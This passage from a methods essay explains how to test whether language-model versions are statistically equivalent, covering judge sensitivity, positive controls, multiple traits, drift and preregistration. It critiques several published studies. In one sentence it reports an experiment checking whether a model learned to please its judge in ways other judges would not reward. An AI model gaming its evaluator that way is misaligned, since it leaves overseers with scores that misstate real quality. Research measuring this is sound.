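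Other settings matter nearly as much. Singh switched off the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's, on 200 of the problems. This changed whether the answer was right on 32% of problems, compared with an average of 28.7% for swapping in a compressed copy. Accuracy fell by 10 points on the maths problems and rose by 4.5 points on MMLU. The experiment covered only one small model, so the effects may differ in size in larger ones.

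### Freezing the instrument

The analyst should first fix the judge version, its instructions, the rating scale, the answer filter and the settings for the chat versions. The same judge should score both versions' answers in one run, in random order and without version labels. Saving the answers lets another judge score them later, even if the old version is no longer available.

If another company hosts the judge, a dated version name does not fully guarantee that the judge stays the same, because the company can change how it serves the model without saying so. Rescoring a few dozen saved reference answers before each comparison can reveal such a change. A judge that stays the same can still miss real differences, so the analyst also has to check which differences it can detect.

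### Checking for ceilings and floors

A measure has a ceiling if many answers already get the highest possible score. Suppose a judge gives 80% of the old version's answers 7 out of 7 for warmth. A warmer version cannot score higher on those prompts, so the average will miss much of the change. Safety tests have the same problem when the dangerous requests are too blatant. If both versions refuse all of them, the test gives little evidence of how either version handles less obviously dangerous requests.

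Scores can also be too close to chance to show a difference. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, small language models did about as well as guessing, scoring about 25% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, and about 50% on WinoGrande, which has two. One model predicted text clearly better than the others but had no advantage on these tests.

Before running the equivalence test, the analyst should check how the scores are distributed, including the shares at the top, at the bottom and at the most common value. If more than half the scores on a rating scale have the same value, the scale may be hiding differences, though such a share is normal for yes-or-no scores. Harder prompts or a scale with more room at the top or bottom often help. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can also separate answers that would both have received a 7.

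### Comparing a version with itself

Next, the analyst puts two fresh sets of answers from the old version through the whole procedure. The estimated difference should be close to zero, and the test should usually pass. With the accurate judge, 400 prompts and a margin of 0.15, it would pass about 91% of the time. If it fails repeatedly, the test may be too small, or something in the procedure, such as a setting that changed between runs, may be creating differences.

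Rerunning a judge to see whether its results change cannot detect insensitivity, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass perfectly. Only 2.7% of the collapsed Mistral judge's top-ranked proposals changed between two runs, compared with 38% for its predecessor. The new judge looked more consistent because most proposals were tied and a fixed rule broke the ties.

### Including a version that should fail

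The analyst also needs a positive control to detect insensitivity. This is a version that differs from the old one by about the margin, and the equivalence test should not declare the two equivalent. The analyst has to establish the size of the difference without using the judge under examination, because an insensitive judge would underestimate it.

Replacing 20 ordinary answers out of 1,000 with refusals raises the refusal rate by exactly two percentage points. For warmth, the analyst can instruct the old version to be cold and ask people to rate its answers. If they rate the cold answers 1.5 points lower on average, replacing a random 10% of the original answers with cold ones lowers average warmth by about 0.15 points.

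With the standard errors in the first table, the accurate judge would typically measure a fall of 0.15, with a 90% interval from 0.08 to 0.22, and the control would fail the equivalence test, as it should. The insensitive judge would typically measure a fall of 0.06, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 0.09. The control would then pass the test, which shows that this judge cannot support a claim of equivalence at this margin.

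The same procedure should also pass the old version when the analyst compares it with itself, because a test with only 20 prompts would fail almost everything, including the control. The analyst can then use a control with a larger difference to estimate how much the judge shrinks differences. If a control that is 0.30 points colder appears only 0.12 colder, the judge registers about 40% of the change. Dividing the insensitive judge's interval for the new version, 0.09 to 0.15, by 0.4 gives about 0.23 to 0.37, which matches the accurate judge's result. This correction assumes that the judge shrinks both differences by the same proportion, and a full analysis would include the uncertainty in the 40%.

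A control also tests sensitivity only to the kind of change it contains. A judge that detects missing sympathy may still fail to detect sarcasm, so the analyst should include in the controls the changes users are likely to care about.

#### A control in a study of model designs

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a control of this kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small subnetworks. The ten pairs that passed at a margin of 0.03 came from five routing designs. The researchers also tested a standard linear router, which fell outside the margin because its prediction error was 0.033 lower than the best of the five. The ten passes are more convincing because a gap barely larger than the margin failed the test.

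The control was imperfect, though, because the researchers trained the linear router only once. Retraining one of the five designs from a different random start moved its error by 0.013, so another run of the linear router might have landed inside the margin. This router was also the model that had no advantage on the near-chance tests. If the researchers had based a claim of equivalence on those tests, the control would have given them reason to doubt it.

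#### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial demonstrates this ability when it finds one drug better than another, but not when it finds them alike, because two drugs also look alike if neither worked. For example, even effective antidepressants often fail to beat a placebo, so similar results for two antidepressants may mean only that the trial could not detect an effect.

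The most direct safeguard is a three-group trial comparing the new drug, an established drug and a placebo. According to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the established drug should beat the placebo by about as much as in earlier trials. The agency also warns that even unsystematic flaws in a trial can make treatments look more alike. Giving patients a placebo is often unethical when an effective treatment exists, and researchers then have to argue from earlier trials that theirs was sensitive enough. Developers can usually include a deliberately worsened model in place of the placebo, since it only has to answer test prompts.

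The control's effect should also not be much larger than the smallest difference the test needs to detect. For example, some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat, which can lead to dangerous rhythms. Under *E14 Questions and Answers* (2012) from ICH, which coordinates drug regulators' rules, a study that finds no such effect needs a positive control that is known to lengthen the interval. The study must be able to detect an increase of about 5 milliseconds, but Applied Clinical Trials' *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity* reports that moxifloxacin, the usual control, typically adds 10 or more. A study could therefore detect moxifloxacin's effect and still miss an increase of 5 milliseconds. Similarly, a warmth test that fails a version 1.5 points colder may still pass one that is 0.30 points colder.

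## Many traits at once and many versions in a row

The warmth comparison tested one trait of one new version. A developer who promises users the same character makes a claim about several traits, and usually repeats it at the next update. Passing separate tests does not always support the combined claim.

### When every trait has to pass

Suppose a developer claims that a new version matches the old one on ten traits, each with its own margin. The analyst runs the two one-sided tests on each trait at the 5% level and declares the versions equivalent only if all ten pass. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and in 1996 Berger and Hsu wrote about using it to compare drugs.

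The procedure needs no correction for the number of traits because requiring more tests to pass cannot make a mistaken pass more likely. The two one-sided tests need no correction for the same reason. The true error rate is often far below 5%. For example, if two independent traits both lie exactly at the edge of their margins, both tests pass by mistake only 0.25% of the time.

The drawback is a loss of power. The table assumes that the traits are independent, vary as much as warmth did, and do not truly differ between the versions.

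| Number of traits | Chance that all pass with 80% power each | Power each needs for 80% overall | Prompts for a margin of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 310 |
| 5 | 33% | 95.6% | 480 |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% | 560 |
| 40 | 0.01% | 99.4% | 700 |

An analyst who plans each test separately will almost certainly fail to show equivalence on all ten traits, even if the two versions are the same on every one. The remedy is to plan the tests together, which takes about 250 more prompts for ten traits than for one. The increase is fairly small because a judge model can score the same answers for every trait, as it did for the 40 traits in the study by Findeis and colleagues.

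Correlated traits, such as warmth and empathy, pass together more often than the table suggests. Some traits also need larger samples than others. If nine tests have 99% power and the tenth has 50%, all ten pass only 46% of the time, so the analyst should base the sample size on the trait that needs the largest sample.

### Claiming that some traits are unchanged

If only seven of the ten traits pass, reporting those seven as unchanged does require a correction, because each of the ten tests could have passed by mistake. If all ten traits were at the edge of their margins, at least one would pass wrongly about 40% of the time. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger contrasts the intersection-union method with the union-intersection method, which needs stricter individual tests to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

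The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the error rate by the number of tests. With ten traits, each is tested at 0.5%, so its 99% interval has to fit inside the margin. For warmth, that raises the number of prompts needed from 310 to about 540. The developer can avoid the correction by naming the essential traits before seeing the data. If those are warmth, candour and refusals of dangerous requests, all three have to pass at 5%, and any separate claim about the other seven still needs the correction.

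When researchers test for differences, the same correction makes versions look more alike. Findeis and colleagues used Bonferroni's method to decide which traits differed significantly from GPT-4o, and greyed out the rest in their charts. If the correction covers all 40 traits, each needs a p-value below 0.00125. This stricter threshold prevents many false alarms but also misses more real differences, so a greyed-out trait is even weaker evidence of sameness than a non-significant result without the correction.

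### Composite scores

An analyst could avoid multiple tests by averaging the traits into a single character score, but a gain on one trait can hide a loss on another. If warmth rises by 0.30 points and candour falls by 0.30, the average does not move. Averaging also dilutes a change in a single trait. With ten traits and a margin of 0.15 on the average, one trait could fall by almost 1.5 points while the others stayed the same. The analyst could instead square the differences, average them and take the square root. Gains and losses would no longer cancel, but with the same margin one trait could still move by 0.47 points.

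A composite score makes sense when its user would accept a loss on one trait in exchange for a gain on another. A company that cares about the total cost of refusals and wrong answers can weight each by its cost and test the total. But there is no agreed way to weigh warmth against candour, and people who valued a model's candour are unlikely to accept extra warmth instead.

### How small changes add up

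Suppose each of five updates makes a model 0.10 points colder. Each change is within the margin of 0.15, so with enough prompts every version will pass an equivalence test against the one before it. After the fifth update, the model is 0.50 points colder than the original, which is more than the 0.40 fall that most readers noticed in the invented anchor study.

All five tests gave the correct result, because each difference was smaller than the margin. Testing more prompts would only make each update more likely to pass. Equivalence within a margin is not transitive, so A can be equivalent to B and B to C without A being equivalent to C.

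The total would grow more slowly if the updates went in random directions. If each shift were a random draw with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10, the typical distance from the original after five updates would be about 0.22 points, and the model would be outside the margin about half the time. But developers often train successive versions towards the same goal, such as less flattery or shorter answers, so they can't count on the changes cancelling out.

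### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers have the same problem with non-inferiority trials, and call it biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* that when a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for testing the next generation, effectiveness can decline over time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original.

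That article also shows that the problem gets worse when participants switch treatments. If 10% switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Similarly, if some requests meant for a new model version went to the old one, the measured difference between the versions would shrink.

Medical devices are a close parallel to software because manufacturers release them in generations. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of biocreep when researchers test new stents and valves only against the previous generation. Many of the trials had relative margins above 1.5, which would allow a risk more than 50% higher than the comparison treatment's. Regulators ask for tighter limits, but *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered trials, concluded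 that the chosen margins do not prevent a loss of effect on average.

How often this leads to ineffective drugs depends partly on whether a drug's effect stays constant from trial to trial. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated a placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, in which each new drug had to retain at least half the effect of the current standard. When effects stayed constant, ineffective drugs were approved in at most 6% of the simulated series. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45%, this rose to as much as 16.3%. Larger trials reduced it only to about 10%.

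The low rates under constant conditions are less reassuring for model versions than for drugs. In the main simulations, a new drug replaced the standard only if its estimated effect was larger, so the standard's effectiveness tended to rise and fall instead of steadily declining. But developers often replace a model version for reasons unrelated to its character, such as cost or coding ability.

One of the simulations resembles model updates more closely because the quality of new drugs depended on the current standard. On average, each new drug was weaker than that standard by about a quarter of the first drug's effect, and the share of responsive patients fell over time. Ineffective drugs were approved in 23% of the series, compared with none when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed.

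When Everson-Stewart and Emerson treated the standard's estimated effect as exact, ineffective drugs won approval in up to 48% of the series. A developer makes a similar mistake by comparing a new version with the old one's published score as if that score had no sampling error.

### Limiting the total change

*A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original reference drug's placebo trials instead of relying only on the latest comparison. Model developers can similarly keep a fixed reference version and test every new version against it. They can also limit the total change allowed or narrow the margin for each update.

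| Remedy | Result for five updates of 0.10 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each version with a fixed reference, margin 0.15 | The second update fails | Successive versions can still differ by almost 0.30 |
| Add up the measured changes, total allowance 0.15 | The second update exceeds the allowance | The uncertainty grows with every update |
| Use a margin of 0.03 for each update | The first update fails | Each comparison needs about 7,700 prompts |

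A fixed reference is usually the best choice, but it does not rule out a sudden change between versions. If one version is 0.14 points warmer than the reference and the next is 0.14 points colder, both are within the margin, but users would experience a drop of 0.28 points in a single update. The analyst should therefore test each version against both the reference and the previous version. If both comparisons have to pass, the intersection-union rule applies and neither needs a correction for multiple testing.

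A developer might set a different margin for each comparison, allowing 0.15 points between successive versions and 0.25 from the reference, reasoning that people get used to gradual change. But someone who returns after a year will notice the whole change at once, so the wider margin needs as much justification as any other.

Adding up the changes works poorly if each comparison uses a new set of prompts. With 400 prompts per update, the standard error of the total after five updates is 0.045 × √5, or about 0.10. The 90% interval then extends 0.17 points either side, so the series would fail even if the model had not changed. A direct comparison with the reference has a standard error of 0.045. If the analyst uses the same prompts and saved answers throughout, the intermediate versions cancel out and the total equals the direct comparison.

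Narrower margins do give a guarantee. If the total change over five updates exceeds 0.15, at least one update must have exceeded 0.03, and the test had at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing that update. But the developer has to know the number of updates in advance, because a sixth update with the same margin would raise the allowed total to 0.18.

When a developer changes a model's character on purpose, for example to reduce flattery, it should announce the change and choose a new reference. Widening the equivalence margin until the new version passes would hide the change from users.

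#### When the reference is retired

A fixed reference works only while the analyst can still get answers from it, so it's worth saving a large set of answers before the developer withdraws it. Findeis and colleagues used saved answers to compare the public release of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that had appeared on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They couldn't query the experimental version, but the leaderboard's team had published its answers. They put the same prompts to the public model and found very large differences. The experimental version was more verbose (a strength of 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95).

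Saved answers can't show how the old version would have replied to a new prompt or continued a conversation. Later versions may also have seen the prompts in training. Any sampling error in the saved answers affects every later comparison. This happened in the biocreep simulations, where the first drug's estimated effect was larger in series that eventually approved an ineffective drug (0.658 on a logarithmic scale) than in the others (0.553). Collecting several answers to each prompt while the old version is still available reduces this error.

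If the developer has to choose a new reference, the change up to that point still counts toward the margin. Suppose the 90% interval puts the new reference 0.02 to 0.08 points colder than the original. To stay within 0.15 points of the original, later versions can be at most 0.07 points colder than the new reference. Testing a margin of 0.07 takes about 1,400 prompts instead of 310. Resetting the margin to 0.15 would allow the same creep as before, but with more time between steps.

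### Changes under one product name

These remedies depend on people knowing when a version changes. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) found three changes that were barely visible in the chat interface, if at all. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev queried five chatbot configurations twice a day through their ordinary chat interfaces. Each configuration scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to 5 and of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, and gave a confidence rating and a short comment for each.

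| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's Think mode | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Six days from 18 to 24 September | From 27 September onwards | Five days from 15 to 21 September |
| Related event | The model reported a later cutoff date for its knowledge | Mistral moved the account to a new interface | The episode ended when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
| What changed | Comments were 16% longer, and reforms got lower scores | Confidence in scores for actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and comments on them nearly tripled in length | At high effort, the share of zero scores for actions rose from 0.3% to 8.0% |
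| What stayed about the same | Size of the scores for actions, and confidence in them | Distance from other chatbots' scores for reforms | Length of comments and reported cutoff date |

The timing suggests that the companies changed something while keeping the same model names, but it does not show what. Vasilyev could not explain the Opus episode and identified its five days by looking at the data. Comparing all days before the Opus 5.5 release with all days after it still gave significant differences on 11 of 12 measures. Vasilyev cites an earlier study, published in 2025, in which Cen and colleagues questioned twelve models nearly every day throughout the 2024 US election season. They saw both slow drift and sudden jumps, and only some of the jumps coincided with known updates.

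Whether an analyst would have noticed these changes depends on the measure. Tracking only the size of Sonnet's scores for presidential actions would probably have missed its change. A composite could also have hidden the change in Opus, whose scores moved towards zero for all four administrations, so positive scores fell and negative ones rose. Across all five configurations, the 40 actions averaged only about 0.1, because the positive and negative scores nearly cancelled. Shrinking every score by a quarter would barely change that average.

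A fixed testing schedule can also miss a change in behaviour. Sonnet 5 briefly returned to its usual behaviour on Tuesday 22 September, in the middle of its unusual period, so someone who tested it every Tuesday would have missed the whole episode.

Some apparent drift most likely comes from changes in item order. Vasilyev changed the order each day, and scores for actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than within the same day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral. Two runs with identical prompts therefore underestimate same-version variation if later tests use a different order.

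#### Levels and directions

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, used an API to test whether a model would give part of its money to a partner. When it had no information about the partner, the share of decisions to give rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model string, the identifier used to request the model, stayed the same. With 24 decisions per condition, the usual number in the study, a rise of that size would have a 95% interval from about 11 to 55 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

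The direction of several effects held across model versions. A report that the partner had kept money earlier still reduced giving, and a report about someone else still had no detected effect. The response to the number of negative reports still did not detectably depend on group size. But a strong response to reports that gave a percentage appeared in one version but not another.

Two of the three stable findings are therefore failures to detect an effect, which is weak evidence in such small samples. A model that gives every time in 24 decisions could still have a true giving rate as low as 88%. Wu and Xiao say that their group-size result does not prove equivalence. The comparison also covers different models, because the paper's "primary engine" was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12 July and Claude Sonnet 5 from 13 July.

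Wu and Xiao conclude that directions are more reproducible than levels, and they give the model and date for every level they report. A claim such as "the model is warmer with bereaved users than with people asking about tax" may therefore stay true for longer than a claim about its average warmth. But that claim would not reassure users who found a newer version colder in both situations.

### How long a declaration lasts

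If an auditor holds the weights and controls the settings, a finding that two versions are equivalent remains valid as long as people use them for the same kinds of request. If a company hosts the model, the finding holds only while the company keeps serving the version the auditor tested. A finding about a product name covers only the dates of the test, as the six unusual days of Sonnet 5 show.

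Regular checks can extend a declaration of equivalence, but small checks detect only large changes. Suppose an analyst compares a hosted model with a fixed reference on 50 new prompts a day. If scores vary as much as before, the daily difference in warmth has a standard error of about 0.13 points. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off by chance about once a year and would reliably detect only shifts well above 0.38 points.

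Combining a week of checks gives 350 prompts, which is enough for an equivalence test with a margin of 0.15 if the versions are equally warm. The result describes the weekly average, which would fall by only about 0.04 if the model were 0.30 points colder on a single day.

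## Judging a published claim of sameness

Most people who read that two model versions behave alike did not run the test and can't repeat it, especially if the company has withdrawn the old version. They can still judge the claim by asking five questions, in this order:

1. Did the researchers state a margin, and if so, when did they choose it and why?
2. Did they run an equivalence test, or only fail to find a significant difference?
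3. Could the measure have detected a change as large as the margin?
4. Was the sample large enough, counting only independent observations?
5. Can outsiders check the result for each item?

Readers can often fix a failure on the first two questions themselves. They can choose their own margin, and they can usually calculate an interval from the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. Recalculating will not help if the measure could not detect a change.

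### A claim that empathy did not change

Many users who objected to losing GPT-4o described its successors as cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that complaint on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They scripted the user's side of 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and panic attacks. They ran each script five times per model, for 70 conversations per model, and a judge model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Empathy averaged 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. An ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.115), and they call measured empathy "statistically identical" across the three.

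Keeman and Keeman set no margin and ran no equivalence test, so the p-value does not support that phrase. A reader can run the test from their figures. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini differ by 0.10 points, with standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63. If the 70 conversations per model are independent, the standard error is √(0.73²/70 + 0.63²/70) = 0.115, and the 90% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.29. The two models therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 points but fail one with a margin of 0.25. The comparisons with o4-mini also pass at 0.3.

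A margin of 0.3 is only 3% of the scale, but it is 0.44 standard deviations because the scores cluster near the top. Nobody has shown whether users would notice a difference of that size. The word "identical" is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. In the eight mental-health scenarios, the same kind of test found a significant difference (p = 0.023). GPT-4o had the lowest average there, at 8.80 against 8.92 and 8.91, which is the opposite of what users complained about.

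#### Fourteen scripts and a high ceiling

The 70 conversations are five repeats of 14 scripts, so they are not really independent. A better analysis would average the five runs of each script and test the 14 differences between the models. The interval could be narrower, because both models faced the same scripts, or wider, because there are only 14 scripts. The models would pass at 0.3 only if the standard deviation of those 14 differences were below about 0.42. Readers can't check this because the paper does not give the empathy averages for each script.

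The measure is a bigger worry. The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which left little room for one to score better than another. The judge did detect changes in other qualities, but Keeman and Keeman included no deliberately colder version to show that it could detect a loss of empathy. They also had not yet compared its scores with those of human experts.

The set-up may also have made the models more alike. Every model was instructed to "be warm", although the paper describes the result as default behaviour. The GPT-4o version dated from August 2024 and lacked later updates that many of its users would have known. GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Even a perfect equivalence test would cover only those versions under that instruction.

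The paper discloses that its first author founded the company that develops and operates the scoring tool. The conclusion that people misread a model's character until someone measures it with such a tool suits the company. However, the researchers had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy, and they published the scripts and settings. They offer the scores for individual replies only on request. This conflict of interest is a reason to want those scores made public, but it is not evidence that the result is wrong.

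#### What did change

The same conversations also showed clear differences in crisis detection (recognising signs of danger) and advice safety (not giving advice that should come from a professional). The intervals below again treat the conversations as independent.

| Score from 1 to 10 | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 | +0.10 | −0.09 to 0.29 |
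| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 9.20 | +0.79 | 0.30 to 1.28 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.28 | −0.42 | −0.79 to −0.05 |
| Weighted total of all six qualities | 9.07 | 9.20 | +0.13 | −0.08 to 0.34 |

In a script where a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection on the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. Each average comes from only five runs. In the script about panic attacks, advice safety fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. These changes partly cancel, so most of the difference disappears from the total score. Someone who read only the total could have concluded that the models handled vulnerable users in much the same way.

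Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remember GPT-4o's best moments because its scores varied more. But its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and less than o4-mini's. It seems at least as likely that users meant something by "empathy" that the scoring rules leave out, such as humour or a familiar tone.

### Eight models within five points

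*Response drift across frontier large language models* does better on the first two questions because it states a margin and runs equivalence tests. Forty-seven people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions by how closely each answer matched an expert-written reference. The researchers converted the 1-to-5 ratings into deviation scores from 0 (a perfect match) to 100. Eight of the models averaged between 77.6 and 80.5. According to the article, all 28 pairs among these eight were equivalent within five points, and 24 within three.

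The researchers call the five-point margin "pre-specified" but cite no public registration. They argue that five points is negligible beside the gap between these eight models and the two best, Claude and Gemini, which they put at 30 to 48 points across subjects. Those gaps come from the same ratings as the equivalence tests, so even if the researchers chose the margin beforehand, they can't have based it on the gaps. The range also leaves out the smallest gap they report, 19.2 points for specialist knowledge.

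Even with the right figures, the argument would be weak, because a larger difference elsewhere does not make a smaller one negligible. Five points of deviation equal 0.2 points on the rating scale. Whether that matters depends on what people use the answers for, which the article doesn't discuss.

#### Rerunning the test

The methods section describes an unpaired test, although every model answered the same questions. The reported results don't fit an unpaired test. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B are among the pairs furthest apart, with a difference of 2.9 points. An unpaired analysis gives a 90% interval from about 0.6 to just over 5 points, so this pair would narrowly fail at a five-point margin. At a three-point margin, fewer than half of the 28 pairs would pass. The supplementary table that should contain the equivalence results lists only tests of no difference, so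 it doesn't show which analysis the researchers ran.

The article prints every model's average on every question, which is enough to run the paired test. The 90% interval for the difference between Llama and Qwen runs from about 2.1 to 3.7 points, so they pass as equivalent with a margin of five points and fail with a margin of three, as the article says. But the interval is also well above zero (t is about 6), so the two models do differ, and the article is wrong to call all eight models "statistically indistinguishable". On one question about conversation, Llama and Qwen were 17.7 points apart.

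#### What the ratings can show

The eight models received average ratings of about 1.8 or 1.9, close to the bottom of the scale, which may have compressed the differences between them. The raters clearly separated Claude and Gemini from the rest, so the measure can detect a gap of about 30 points. But that gap is six times the margin, so detecting it is weak evidence that the measure would detect a gap of five points.

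The score also measures distance from a single reference answer, so two models can score the same while giving very different answers. The results support the claim that these eight models match the references about equally badly. A company choosing between them for another purpose would need to test them for that purpose.

### An audit of compression claims

These two studies at least included enough information for readers to calculate intervals. Singh audited claims that a compressed model matches its original and found that many came with less information. The audit covered 17 claims from method papers, official model cards and vendors' documentation. Singh excluded one because the sentence recorded as the claim did not appear in its source.

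None of the 16 eligible claims stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a numerical result, such as the share of the original's score that the copy kept. None of the 16 included item-level results for the tasks it covered, although three sources released them for other tasks.

Singh could not assess five claims numerically. Four lacked information such as the sample size or the original model's score, and the fifth used a graded measure that did not suit the calculation. Of the other 11, ten were based on tests with enough items for a two-point margin, according to Singh's tables. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, fell slightly short, with 1,838 items when 2,010 were needed. It would have had enough if churn were a little lower than Singh assumed. But the sample sizes in Singh's tables give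 low statistical power, and correcting this would raise the number of items needed by nearly 40%, so some of the ten might also fall short.

Even when there are enough items to make the paired test worth running, outsiders need item-level results to run it and find out whether the models would pass. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and many may well be true.

Singh ran the tests where item-level results were public. Of the 1,707 comparisons that also supplied the churn figures, only 121 showed equivalence within two points, and 1,207 (about 71%) showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Many of these comparisons covered small parts of a benchmark, so most of the inconclusive results are probably due to too few items.

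The audit may also have missed the vaguest claims. Singh compared six model cards from one publisher that offered the same kind of evidence. Three stated the claim in prose, two put the scores side by side, and one made the claim only in a table cell. The audit counted only claims made in prose or captions, so it would have missed a company that lets readers draw the conclusion themselves.

#### The five-line standard

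Singh proposes that anyone who claims two similar models are equivalent should do five things:

- Declare a margin.
- Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
- Report churn beside the net difference.
- Give the sample size and the size the test required.
- Release the item-level results.

Singh intends the standard to apply to successive versions as well as compressed copies. It works best for right-or-wrong items. For graded scores such as empathy, the spread of per-prompt differences can replace churn.

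The standard requires a margin, but it doesn't require a reason for the margin or evidence that the measure could detect a difference of that size. A developer could meet all five lines with a ten-point margin and a test on which both versions score 99%. Two more lines would mostly fix this, one giving the reason for the margin and the other reporting the result for a control version that should fail the equivalence test.

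### Bounds computed after the fact

The smallest margin at which GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would pass an equivalence test for empathy, called their exclusion bound, is 0.29 points. A researcher can validly calculate this bound after seeing the data. If the assumptions hold, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the true difference is no larger than the bound in either direction.

But if someone decides only after seeing the bound that 0.29 points is too small to matter, the test cannot fail. With the same averages and spread but only ten conversations per model, the bound would be about 0.63. A researcher could then adopt a margin of 0.65 and still claim equivalence from much weaker evidence.

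A clinic that had already decided on other grounds that half a point of empathy was negligible would find 0.29 small enough, subject to the doubts about the measure. The study would be inconclusive for a clinic that had set its limit at 0.2.

A bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. In one experiment in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a model revised research proposals over six rounds using a judge's feedback. The experiment tested whether the model would learn to please that judge in ways other judges would not reward. It ruled out an extra gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more, but the paper warns that smaller gains could build up over repeated runs.

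### How to choose a pass

A developer can make its versions look alike without inventing any data by choosing a wider margin. Suppose the new version is 0.15 points warmer and the test has 400 prompts, with the same spread as before. At a margin of 0.15, the versions wrongly pass 5% of the time. They pass about 30% of the time at a margin of 0.20, and about 72% at 0.25. All three margins would look reasonable in a published table.

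A developer can also raise its chance of passing by trying several measures, though this works less well. If it keeps the margin at 0.15, tries five independent sets of prompts and reports only one that passes, the chance of a false pass rises from 5% to about 23%. Picking a measure that is unlikely to show a change works better. For example, the developer might use easy prompts that both versions answer warmly, tell both versions to be warm, report an average over many topics, or compare the new version with whichever old one it most resembles.

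These problems can arise in good faith. A team that believes its new version is fine will tend to regard a failed test as faulty and fix the prompts, and it has less reason to look for faults in a test that passed. People who want to show a difference can be tempted to insist on a very narrow margin or search 40 traits for the one that changed.

### What preregistration can prevent

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before collecting data. For language models, the plan has to cover more than it does in psychology. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) say it should specify the prompts, the sampling settings, the rules for reading and rejecting answers, the scoring formula and the rule for choosing the model. They also propose confirming a result on a model that has not yet been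 released, because findings that come from trying many settings often disappear on another model.

The same idea can work for comparing versions. An auditor or a group of users could register the prompts, judge and margins before the new version comes out, when they can't yet adjust them to fit its answers. A developer can't offer the same assurance, because it can test the new version privately before registering anything.

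A registered plan makes it harder to move the margin, switch direction, drop a trait that failed or stop when the results look favourable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, an early result from nine cases looked significant but disappeared at the registered sample size. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* left three comparisons inconclusive instead of widening its registered margins. It also released the plan, a log of departures from it and item-level records.

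Plans still need interpretation, as Singh's audit shows. The registered protocol set a margin of two points and added that each claim's own margin would apply "when it states one". No source stated one, but for a time Singh treated the largest difference each source had reported as its margin. On this reading, the number of claims with too few items rose from one to five, then fell to four when Singh ruled another claim out. The figure of four was public for ten days before Singh withdrew it and returned to the two-point margin, which brought the number back to one. Preregistration did not prevent the mistake, but readers could see what had changed and why.

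Registering a margin in advance can't make it reasonable or make a judge model sensitive. If Keeman and Keeman had registered a margin of 0.3, their claim would have rested on a proper test, but the scores would still have been near the ceiling and there would still have been only 14 scripts.

### Letting someone else set the margin

An outside party can set the margin so that a developer can't choose one to suit its own results. A regulator could set the margin for refusals of dangerous requests, and a customer could write one into a contract. For warmth, a panel that includes regular users could choose the margin from the results of an anchor study.

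This protection is limited if the developer still chooses the measure. With the insensitive judge from the earlier example, a real difference of 0.30 points appeared as 0.12 and passed at a margin of 0.15. The outside body should also help choose the prompts, the judge and the control versions, and keep some prompts secret until the test.

Outsiders also have an interest in how wide the margin is. Users campaigning to keep an old version could demand a margin so narrow that the test would need many thousands of prompts. A customer paying for the test might prefer a wider one. The body that sets the margin should publish its reasons before anyone compares the versions.
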